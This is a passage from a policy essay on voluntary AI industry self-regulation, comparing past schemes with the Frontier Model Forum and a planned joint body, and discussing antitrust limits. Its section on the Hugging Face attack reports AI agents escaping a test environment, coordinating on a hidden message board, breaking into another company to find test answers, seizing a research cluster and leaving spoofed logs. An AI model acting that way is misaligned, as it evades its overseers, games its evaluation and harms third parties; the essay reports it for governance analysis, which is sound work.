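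*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked without penalties for members who fell short. It used the toxic-release reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

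To compare plants fairly, King and Lenox first had to allow for how poisonous each chemical was. They calculated a plant's total emissions *E* as

*E* = Σ *e*/*q*

where *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and *q* is the size of accidental spill, in pounds, that triggers emergency action. The most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, have a *q* of 1. Isopropyl alcohol has a *q* of 5,000, so a plant would have to release 5,000 pounds of it to score as badly as it would for one pound of arsenic. King and Lenox then estimated what a plant of the same size, in the same branch of the industry, would normally emit that year. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its type.

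Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. But that test depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect. There is fairly good reason to doubt that the programme sped up its members' progress, and weaker reason to think that it slowed them down.

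The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it.

#### Did the programme attract the firms with the hardest problems?

A firm might join a programme because its pollution is unusually hard to reduce, and it would then improve slowly whatever the programme did. In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that King and Lenox's main comparison did not correct for this. In their own analysis, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying.

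If local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although New Jersey's rules don't directly reduce pollution in Louisiana. Economists can use such accidental memberships to estimate the programme's own effect on pollution. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana more cheaply.

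*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version, covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress.

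The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In the working paper, which used a somewhat smaller sample, most tests showed no difference in pollution relative to plant size, and only some showed an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution. Neither version found that the programme made members' plants cleaner on average.

King and Lenox argue that a safety programme could increase pollution because membership can act as a "smoke screen". If careful and careless firms are both members, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, and a careless firm that joins may face less pressure to improve.

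#### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

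This estimate is also uncertain. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and they found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

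Still, it makes sense that the programme would do more for safety than for pollution. A plant can prevent many accidents through closer management, which is fairly cheap and reduces its insurance and legal costs. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment, and a firm gains little from reducing a pollutant that the law doesn't restrict. On this account, Responsible Care worked where it reminded executives to do something that already saved their firms money. AI companies may likewise need little persuasion to fix a flaw that would embarrass them the next day, but a long delay to a profitable model would probably be harder to secure because, like new pollution equipment, it is expensive and brings the firm little in return.

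#### What outside certification changed

The trade association's defenders thought these criticisms were out of date. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative named Yosie replied to King and Lenox's findings by pointing out that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme that third parties would verify. From 2005, every member had to have an outside auditor certify its management system.

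If certification helped, members' plants should have improved more after 2005 than similar plants that never needed a certificate. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement.

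According to a federal report cited by the Tuck School of Business, King and Lenox's research directly helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The research may well have helped bring in the auditors, but the two later studies contain little evidence that the auditors made plants cleaner or safer.

The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and reviewing its progress, not whether its emissions were below a particular level. A company with modest goals and tidy records could pass. The audits that the White House Accord requires could have the same problem.

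### The Center for Offshore Safety

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the Oil Spill Commission wanted the oil industry to create a safety institute similar to INPO. According to notes on the commission's presentation published by the blog Bud's Offshore Energy (2010), the institute would audit companies and use real rewards and sanctions. It could not lobby and, in the blog's words, "cannot be the American Petroleum Institute".

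The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the oil industry's main lobby in Washington, and it also writes technical standards. The Oil Spill Commission thought that API's lobbying compromised its standards. For years API had fought a rule that would have required every offshore operator to adopt a complete safety management system, although Britain had required something similar for almost two decades. An industry representative told the commission that API's safety proposals increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", meaning what nearly every operator could already manage. The Interior Department had often adopted API's standards as regulations, so their weaknesses carried over into federal rules.

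The commission also found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died more than four times as often per hour worked as those in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The general dangers of drilling can't easily explain that difference, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it was API's fault, since the regulators and workforces differed too.

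In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute (API) set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. ISHN's *Petroleum industry to create center for offshore safety* reports that API answered the objection by saying its standards and certification arm would run the Center, with separate funding. API also said that outside accreditation bodies already audited that arm and that independent auditors would check the companies. API (2020) adds that it has developed standards since 1924.

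This is a better answer than it may look. API had the experts, and a new institute would have needed years to recruit its own. Separate funding also makes it harder to punish the Center by cutting its budget. But it doesn't remove the conflict, because API's members still have an interest in both jobs. If the Center writes a strict standard, a regulator may turn it into law, which is exactly what API's lobbyists are paid to prevent. (The Frontier Model Forum's policy against lobbying avoids part of this problem.)

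In 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining strong safety culture for offshore oil and gas operations* repeated the call for an independent body with no advocacy role and suggested separating the Center from API. Companies working in the Gulf of Mexico would have had to join. The Center's director, Charlie Williams, replied in *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (Oil & Gas Journal) that its members already accounted for a significant amount of offshore spending and working hours, and that everyone could use its methods. His reply addressed how many companies the Center reaches, but not who controls it.

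Offshore work has become safer since 2010, according to a later National Academies report described in the magazine Safety+Health. But the government also created a new offshore safety bureau and made safety management systems compulsory in those years, so the Center probably doesn't deserve most of the credit. The report found "little evidence" that companies were working together to improve safety culture, which was the main purpose of an INPO for oil.

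The Center is also the furthest of the four cases from pure self-regulation, because a regulator was present. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz examine how the new federal bureau endorsed API's response to the spill. The bureau thus accepted the arrangement that the commission had warned against.

### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in June 2017, when European governments were threatening to make platforms liable for terrorist material. Of the four schemes, it most resembles the Frontier Model Forum, because rival technology companies fund it, sit on its board and exchange information about a common threat.

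Members share a database of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of images and videos. A company that finds a terrorist video adds its hash to the database. Other members can then search their own sites for copies without receiving the video. Each member decides whether to remove what it finds.

The hardest early test came in March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. By Facebook's count, it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million during upload and taking down about 300,000 that had reached the site. People kept editing the video to evade detection, and Facebook contributed hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions.

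Later that year the founders announced that GIFCT would become an independent organisation with its own staff. The companies kept control of the board but added an Independent Advisory Committee of officials, academics and campaigners. Its first chair was Bjørn Ihler, a survivor of the 2011 massacre on the Norwegian island of Utøya. The committee can only advise, so the companies can proceed despite its objections. The Frontier Model Forum promised outsiders a similar role but apparently never created it.

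Outside assessments have been critical, mostly of GIFCT's secrecy. In 2020 the legal scholar evelyn douek called such arrangements "content cartels", because a few large companies can decide in private what many smaller ones take down. That summer, fifteen human rights groups wrote to GIFCT's director with similar worries and also objected to having government officials on the advisory committee. In 2021 the consultancy BSR, in a human rights assessment commissioned by GIFCT, warned that the database focused disproportionately on Islamist groups, partly because it relied on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT responded by widening its criteria to cover material such as attackers' manifestos.

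None of this work established how much terrorist material the database keeps off the internet. Outsiders cannot check which videos the hashes represent or what each company does after finding a match. The number of hashes is a poor measure of how much is removed, because a company could add thousands and remove very little.

The scheme also depends on its largest members choosing to stay. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company dismissed many of the staff who dealt with harmful content. In September 2024 Wired reported that the company, by then called X, was leaving GIFCT's board after disputes over money and membership. GIFCT survived, but it had no way to make X, a founding member, stay. Leaving GIFCT did not exempt X from a European Union regulation that, since June 2022, has let national authorities order any platform operating in the EU to remove terrorist content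 within an hour.

### The Entertainment Software Rating Board

The American video-game industry created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994 under threat of legislation. Senators had held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*, and a bill would have created a federal commission to oversee ratings. Congress dropped the bill after publishers set up the ESRB.

A publisher sends the ESRB footage of a game's most extreme content, and trained raters assign an age category, such as M ("mature") for 17 and over. No law requires a rating, but the console makers and large American retailers generally refuse to carry a game without one. The ESRB can also fine a publisher that conceals content.

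In 2005 players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, which had an M rating. The ESRB changed the rating to "adults only", and major retailers took the game off their shelves, which made the decision expensive for the publisher. It had to pay for returned copies and produce a version without the scene.

Ratings do little for parents if shops ignore them. From 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into shops to try to buy M-rated games, R-rated films on DVD and music with a parental advisory label. This was the share who succeeded:

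| Year of survey | M-rated games | R-rated DVDs | Labelled music CDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | Not tested | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | Not tested | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 81% | 83% |
| 2006 | 42% | 71% | 76% |
| 2008 | 20% | 47% | 56% |
| 2010 | 13% | 38% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 30% | 47% |

The figures for games fell fastest between 2003 and 2008. In late 2003 a retailers' association promised that its members would check buyers' ages by the end of 2004. Large chains later joined an ESRB council and agreed to undercover checks of their own. They had good reason to try, because several states passed laws against selling violent games to minors. California's 2005 law would have fined a shop up to $1,000 for each sale. Hillary Clinton and other senators proposed a federal version.

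The legal threat was weaker than it looked, because courts kept blocking laws against selling violent video games to children on free-speech grounds. The Supreme Court struck down California's in June 2011. If shops had been checking ages only because they feared legislation, sales to children should have risen afterwards, but the rate in the FTC's 2012 survey was 13 per cent, the same as before. Perhaps shops had already trained their staff and saw no reason to stop checking, though one later survey can't show how long they continued.

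The FTC tested sales in shops and didn't measure whether children played violent games, which they could borrow from a friend or buy online with a parent's card. The ESRB's record also looks less impressive where its rules might cost publishers significant money. In 2018 it declined to treat loot boxes (randomised prizes that players can pay for) as gambling, and chose to label in-game purchases instead. In 2023 the researcher Leon Xiao checked 100 popular mobile games known to contain loot boxes. In Google's app store, 71 of them lacked the warning label required by an international ratings scheme that the ESRB helps to run.

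### Why did the game ratings do better?

A publisher that defied the ESRB could not easily reach American players, because businesses could refuse to sell its games. By contrast, chemical customers did not generally refuse to buy from firms outside Responsible Care, and X could leave GIFCT's board and still run its website.

The task was also easier, because a shop assistant can ask for proof of age in a few seconds and the shop loses only a few sales. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, which suggests that the cost of complying also matters within a single scheme.

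Independent measurement helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. The chemical industry's emissions data were public, and King and Lenox used them to show that members were doing no better than non-members, but nobody lost a customer or a licence over the result. The FTC tested music shops in the same way as game shops, yet nearly half of the children in its 2012 test could buy a labelled CD. The music label gives no minimum age, and the record companies had no equivalent of the ESRB's arrangements with retailers. Music shops were also closing in large numbers, so they may have been less willing to refuse a sale.

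According to Tuck School of Business, King lists outside pressure or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules among the features that successful schemes share. The ESRB largely has these features. Responsible Care had outside auditors from 2005 but still shows no measurable gain from them, so having one of the features is evidently not enough.

Four cases cannot establish a general rule, particularly when only one is a clear success. They are famous cases rather than a random sample, and their outcomes differ too much to rank precisely. Only Responsible Care has studies that compare members with similar firms outside the scheme. The Oil Spill Commission gives two more examples of failure. A voluntary programme that left investment banks to assess their own risks collapsed in 2008. In the same year, a dam holding coal ash burst in Tennessee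 after the government had deferred to the power companies' voluntary plan. But the commission chose these examples as warnings, so they are no more representative than the other four.

The safest conclusion is that a voluntary scheme can change behaviour when compliance costs little, outsiders can measure it, and someone other than the members can impose a heavy penalty for breaking the rules. SAFA might meet the second condition if it publishes clear standards, but the first is hard to meet because delaying a frontier model is expensive. The third is even harder to meet, because the nearest equivalent to the game shops would be the cloud companies that rent out computing power and sell access to models. The largest of these, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all build frontier models themselves.

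## To whom do the joint bodies answer, and where are the gaps?

The Frontier Model Forum answers mainly to the companies that fund it, and SAFA, as reported, would answer mainly to the three companies planning it. This is not unusual for a trade body. Whether it leaves a gap depends on what counts as accountability.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another. The second party can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first may then face consequences. Bovens calls the second party a forum, but this section uses "reviewer" to avoid confusion with the Frontier Model Forum. A reviewer can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

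Bovens's definition is stricter than everyday usage in some ways. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular person has to read them and ask questions. Consulting people is not enough either, because they influence a decision beforehand but do not judge it afterwards. In other ways the definition is looser. A company can take on the obligation voluntarily, for example by agreeing to an audit. The consequences can be as mild as bad publicity, and someone other than the reviewer can impose them. For instance, an ombudsman often cannot punish an agency but can expose its failings to a parliament that can. Consequences must be possible, but they do not have to follow.

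Bovens wrote about European institutions and officials who exercise public authority. The Forum has no such authority, so it is reasonable to expect less of it than of a regulator. That argument would be weaker for SAFA if it decided who could audit a frontier developer.

### Applying the test

The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board of company employees, which can presumably dismiss him. The Forum must also file a yearly return with the tax authority, which can penalise it or withdraw its tax status. But the tax authority is concerned with whether the Forum is a genuine business league, not with the quality of its safety guidance. Congress could ask about the guidance, and a House subcommittee heard from Meserole in June 2026, but legislators have no regular procedure for reviewing the Forum's work.

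| Step | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand an explanation? | Its board; the tax authority, on finances; Congress, if it chooses | The founding companies; no government overseer |
| What must it disclose? | A yearly tax return | Unknown |
| Who judges its safety work? | Mainly its member companies | Unknown, but no government agency |
| What could follow a failure? | Companies could replace the director or stop paying; the tax authority could act on tax matters | The founders could withdraw; the government could decline to adopt its standards |

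The Forum asks companies applying to join for evidence that they take safety seriously, but it has not described any later check on members. SAFA could ask more of its members, who would report incidents in a common form and use auditors that SAFA had found competent. This could make AI companies more accountable even if SAFA itself were not very accountable.

Some of the companies' representatives still hope for a relationship between SAFA and the US government, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. That could give SAFA a reviewer its founders do not control, if the government had the power to demand answers and was not just invited to meetings.

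### Directors who work for the members

Directors who work for the Forum's member companies judge its work, while their employers decide whether to follow its advice. If the Forum published weak guidance because a member objected to something stricter, that member's own employee on the board would be among the people best placed to notice.

Defenders can reply that industry executives also run INPO, which still gives some of their plants bad grades. Company directors are also useful because they can find the engineer who knows what went wrong. But INPO reports serious problems at particular plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so its directors cannot keep those problems within the industry. The Forum has no public arrangement for reporting serious problems at particular companies to a regulator.

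### No record of compliance

The Forum has not published a record of which members follow its guidance. This is defensible because the guidance is voluntary, but the same defence does not cover the conditions of membership, which a company could stop meeting after it joins without outsiders finding out.

A better defence is that companies have less need to answer to their own trade body now that state governments have begun to check them. Tam's *United States* explains that California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. But these laws won't show whether members act on the Forum's advice, and checking that is also the best way to find out whether the advice is useful.

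### No known sanction

There is no public record of the Forum sanctioning or expelling a member, and all six companies still belonged to it in June 2026. The Forum may have reprimanded a company privately, and its unpublished bylaws may allow expulsion.

On Bovens's definition, a rule that allowed expulsion would count even if the board had never used it, so an empty record is not necessarily a fault. The gap is that outsiders don't know whether such a rule exists, so they cannot tell whether a member has anything to lose.

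Another good argument against expulsion is that a careless company would stop receiving warnings from its rivals, which it probably needs more than anyone, and its rivals would stop hearing about its mistakes. The Forum could avoid this by suspending the company's vote on the board while keeping it in the information exchange. It could also publish the reason for the suspension, which would reduce the reputational benefit the company gets from membership.

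### Companies outside the body

A voluntary body cannot make outsiders answer to it. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members of the Forum in June 2026, so they do not have to explain their models' behavior to it. SAFA would have a similar gap, since its planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round.

Having six companies take part is better than having none, and the Forum plans to bring other frontier developers into its information exchange. But dangerous behaviour also occurs outside its membership. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR has no power over developers, but it could publish a comparison that included companies outside the Forum.

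### No seat for the people affected

Neither the public nor the businesses that use frontier models have a seat on the Forum's board. On 19 November 2026, seven such businesses launched America's AI Deployer Council: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. They complained that corporate America had been "left out of the conversation" on AI policy, according to Mills's *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (2026).

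John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, although those businesses must deal with the risk. He also worried about what would happen if a developer abruptly shut down a model that a company had built into a critical system. Customers experienced something like this when Anthropic switched off two models in June.

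Other companies have also organised separately. Salesforce, Docusign and six other technology companies formed the AI Integrators Council in June 2025 so that firms building AI into their products could help shape new rules, Axios (2025) reported. The council wants influence in Washington rather than a seat on the Forum's board. In August 2026 Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, was recruiting banks, utilities, airlines and others to an alliance that would share information about AI risks, according to CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. More than 40 companies had been approached.

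Large deployers have the resources to build their own channels, but workers, ordinary customers and small developers mostly don't, and the joint bodies don't represent them. Defenders answer that a technical body needs specialists and that elected governments should represent everyone else. That would be more convincing if governments had a clear role. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, an initiative in which developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies share information about software flaws that AI models find. But its purpose is to fix those flaws, and CNA describes no role for it in reviewing the industry's joint bodies.

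Adding seats would not fully close the gap. A deployer on the board could argue for better guidance, which Bovens would call participation, but the board still would not have to justify itself to anyone outside. Resolving Bailey's complaint would instead take a rule requiring developers to tell their business customers about incidents that affect them. SAFA could write one into its standards for incident reporting.

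### Secrecy and security

The Forum has good reason not to publish working jailbreaks or details of attackers, but it could still report confidentially to the government, as INPO does. This might take the form of a yearly report to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, that includes how many warnings members had exchanged and which serious flaws remained unfixed.

Members have some reason to fear such an arrangement. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June followed a discovery by researchers at Amazon, a fellow member of the Forum. After that, a company might hesitate to describe a flaw in its own model if the government would see the description. Officials could reduce this fear by agreeing to use the description only to review the Forum's work, though they might break the agreement if they saw a serious threat.

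### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these arrangements because OpenAI, the company responsible, was a founder of the Forum, while Hugging Face was not a member. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to keep them off the internet. Agents running on these models got online anyway, exchanged information on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

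Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after the agents' activity caused an outage |
| 11–12 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
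| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and connected it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report; METR and Redwood Research published theirs |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission's wider probe became public |

#### Who disclosed it?

Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the attack before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was to blame when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already stopped working.

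Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although a team had seen activity on it in May. An agreement between companies could not have helped much, because the warning had not reached the right people inside OpenAI.

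#### Who investigated it?

OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. It also asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They were not paid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, so they had no fee to lose by criticising OpenAI.

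OpenAI still set important terms. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not the training in May and June when the agents first learned to communicate, or most of the following week, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI described both of those periods itself, but readers had to rely more on its word for them.

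OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because it tells readers that the investigators would have objected to important redactions. Another problem is that, according to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A reviewer who simply accepted a company's logs could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

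OpenAI thus gave a fuller explanation than most companies would have, and outsiders could question part of it. But the duty was largely self-imposed, and METR and Redwood could not penalise OpenAI. A reader of the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* criticised OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get. That is a high standard for a voluntary investigation, but the reader fairly described what was missing.

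#### Which authorities acted?

California later sued OpenAI, partly over the attack. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the leading developers, reports that the FTC was examining how the companies had disclosed and contained a series of incidents with their AI agents. The agency planned to demand documents and compel executives to testify.

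An FTC official confirmed the probe to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure cannot have started it. The probe is still much closer to Bovens's definition than anything the joint bodies have done, because a company has to answer the FTC's demands, and the agency can reach its own conclusions and take the company to court.

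The FTC may not be a neutral reviewer. According to AI Central, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy for locking out competitors. Even if he is right about their motives, he may be a poor judge of whether their precautions work.

#### Did the Forum have any part?

OpenAI's original disclosure and later updates mention CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and the company's own safety committees, but not the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, 2026). Information may still have passed through the Forum privately. The members' agreement covers software vulnerabilities and models that act autonomously, so OpenAI could have used it to warn the other members, who would have had good reason to keep the warning confidential.

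Even if OpenAI did so, the warning would not have reached Hugging Face through the channel, because the Forum describes it as sharing information only with members. OpenAI had to contact Hugging Face directly. When an attack targets a company that only uses or hosts AI models, a channel limited to six developers is a poor substitute for contacting that company.

The incident also shows why a record of compliance would be useful. In June the Forum published advice on securing AI agents, including controls on the environment where they run. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from such an environment. OpenAI may have followed the advice and found it insufficient, or it may not have adopted it yet. The Forum would need to respond differently in each case, but outsiders cannot tell which is true.

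IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the firm's security experts still saw no answer to the broader question of what controls and governance the industry should adopt. The Decoder reported a partial answer from METR, which wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the companies' own investigations. SAFA could make this routine by agreeing on the investigators' access before an incident occurs, because companies won't yet know what they will want to hide.

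### Was the Forum ever meant to police its members?

The strongest defence of the Frontier Model Forum is that critics are judging it by a job it never took on. Its mandates are to identify good practices, advance safety science and help people share information, and a group of specialists can do all three without punishing anyone. Governments that want AI companies to answer for their conduct can question them directly, as California and the FTC have begun to do.

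Penalties could even make the Forum worse at its job. Engineers will describe their mistakes less freely if a rival, regulator or opposing lawyer can use the description against their employer. The FTC probe may soon test this, because the agency plans to demand evidence from METR as well as from the companies, according to AI Central. A developer that might have let METR in after its next incident could decide the legal risk is too great.

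Bovens gives this defence some support. He proposes judging accountability from democratic, constitutional and learning perspectives, and an arrangement may do badly by one standard but well by another. Confidential meetings among experts might help companies learn quickly from mistakes, even though they give the public little control.

Companies can still be candid when an outsider reviews them. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes with help from the airlines and manufacturers involved, and publishes its own findings. It cannot fine them, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Companies that cooperate therefore have some protection, but they do not choose what the public learns.

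The defence would also be much less convincing for SAFA, which is supposed to do more than let experts exchange information. If officials rely on its standards instead of writing their own, SAFA will be doing part of the government's job and will need a reviewer outside the companies. 李 reported that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another such body would necessarily solve the problem of governing AI, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up new institutions.

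## Does competition law let rivals set safety rules together?

US competition (antitrust) law leaves AI companies fairly free to warn one another about threats and to write safety tests together, but much less free to agree on how fast to develop new models. The leading court cases are about engineers, boilers and fuel, so applying them to frontier models involves prediction.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

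Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban most business contracts, since a firm that promises its stock to one customer cannot sell it to another. The Supreme Court therefore reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. Judges use two methods to identify them.

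Some agreements are illegal "per se", or outright. Once a plaintiff proves that rivals agreed to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less, the court does not ask whether they had a good reason. Executives who make such agreements can go to prison for up to ten years.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", in three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can reply that it also benefits competition, such as by producing a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits. Plaintiffs usually fail at the first step, so the judge's choice of method often decides the case.

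Both methods require an agreement, so a company that slows down alone, as Anthropic apparently did in November 2026, does not violate Section 1. Companies that violate it can owe anyone they harmed three times the loss.

The table ranks four activities from least to most risky. The ranking is an inference from older cases, none of which involved AI.

| Activity | Likely treatment | What would increase the risk |
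|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Including release dates, training plans or prices |
| Writing a test standard | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Designing the test so that a rival fails |
| Jointly refusing to deal with firms that fail the test | Either method, depending largely on the group's market power | Controlling something that other firms cannot do without |
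| Agreeing to slow development | Possibly illegal outright | Having no joint project that needs the delay |

### Sharing threat data

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, they meant technical details such as attack signatures, not prices, output or business plans. Most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange seems to fit this description. For example, a warning that a certain prompt defeats a safeguard reveals very little about a company's strategy.

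Warnings about dangerous capabilities are riskier, because a company that learns how far a rival has got might change its own release date. The Forum's staff could reduce this risk by passing on only what the other companies need to protect themselves.

In the exchange about copied models, describing how a copier disguises its accounts is much like describing an attack. But if three companies agree to cut off the same customer, they are jointly refusing to deal, which is a different problem. Each company can avoid this by deciding for itself what to do about the account. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, would not comment on the scheme when asked in April 2026. He said his team discussed information-sharing and collaboration every day, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

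### Writing a test standard

A common test helps buyers compare products, which is good for competition. But the companies writing the test could use it against a competitor.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards body liable under antitrust law for its volunteers' misuse of a safety code. The society publishes the code for boilers, and Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading maker of such devices sat on the volunteer subcommittee that interpreted the code. He helped draft an inquiry to the society, and the subcommittee's chairman prepared an answer implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The society sent the answer on its letterhead, and the market leader's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. The Court reasoned that the volunteers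 had acted with the society's apparent authority, so the society was liable even though it had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it.

The Frontier Model Forum also relies on specialists whom its members employ. If one of these specialists used a working group to discredit a competitor's model, the Forum itself might have to pay damages. It would be sensible to have independent staff review official interpretations and to let the affected company appeal.

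The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 reduced this risk for standards bodies. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the FTC of the work and is found liable, it owes only the actual loss, such as $50 million, instead of three times that amount. A body that wins can also recover its legal fees if the claim against it was frivolous.

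However, the Act does not protect the companies that take part in the standards body, only the body itself. The companies can still owe triple damages. The Act also does not cover price-fixing or dividing up a market. To qualify for protection, a body must have open procedures that balance the interests involved, aim for consensus, and include due process and appeals.

The Forum has not published its bylaws, so it is hard to tell whether it meets these conditions, and a board made up of AI companies does not obviously balance the interests involved. SAFA would have the same difficulty if only its three founders wrote the rules. Either body could instead take its drafts to an established standards committee, such as INCITS, which already has suitable procedures. That would be slower and give the companies less control, but the conditions are largely meant to limit their control.

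Another federal statute gives similar protection to joint research ventures and the companies in them. It could help members that want to develop safety tools together. Holland & Knight says the existing statutes only partly protect agreements to slow development.

### Refusing to deal with firms that fail

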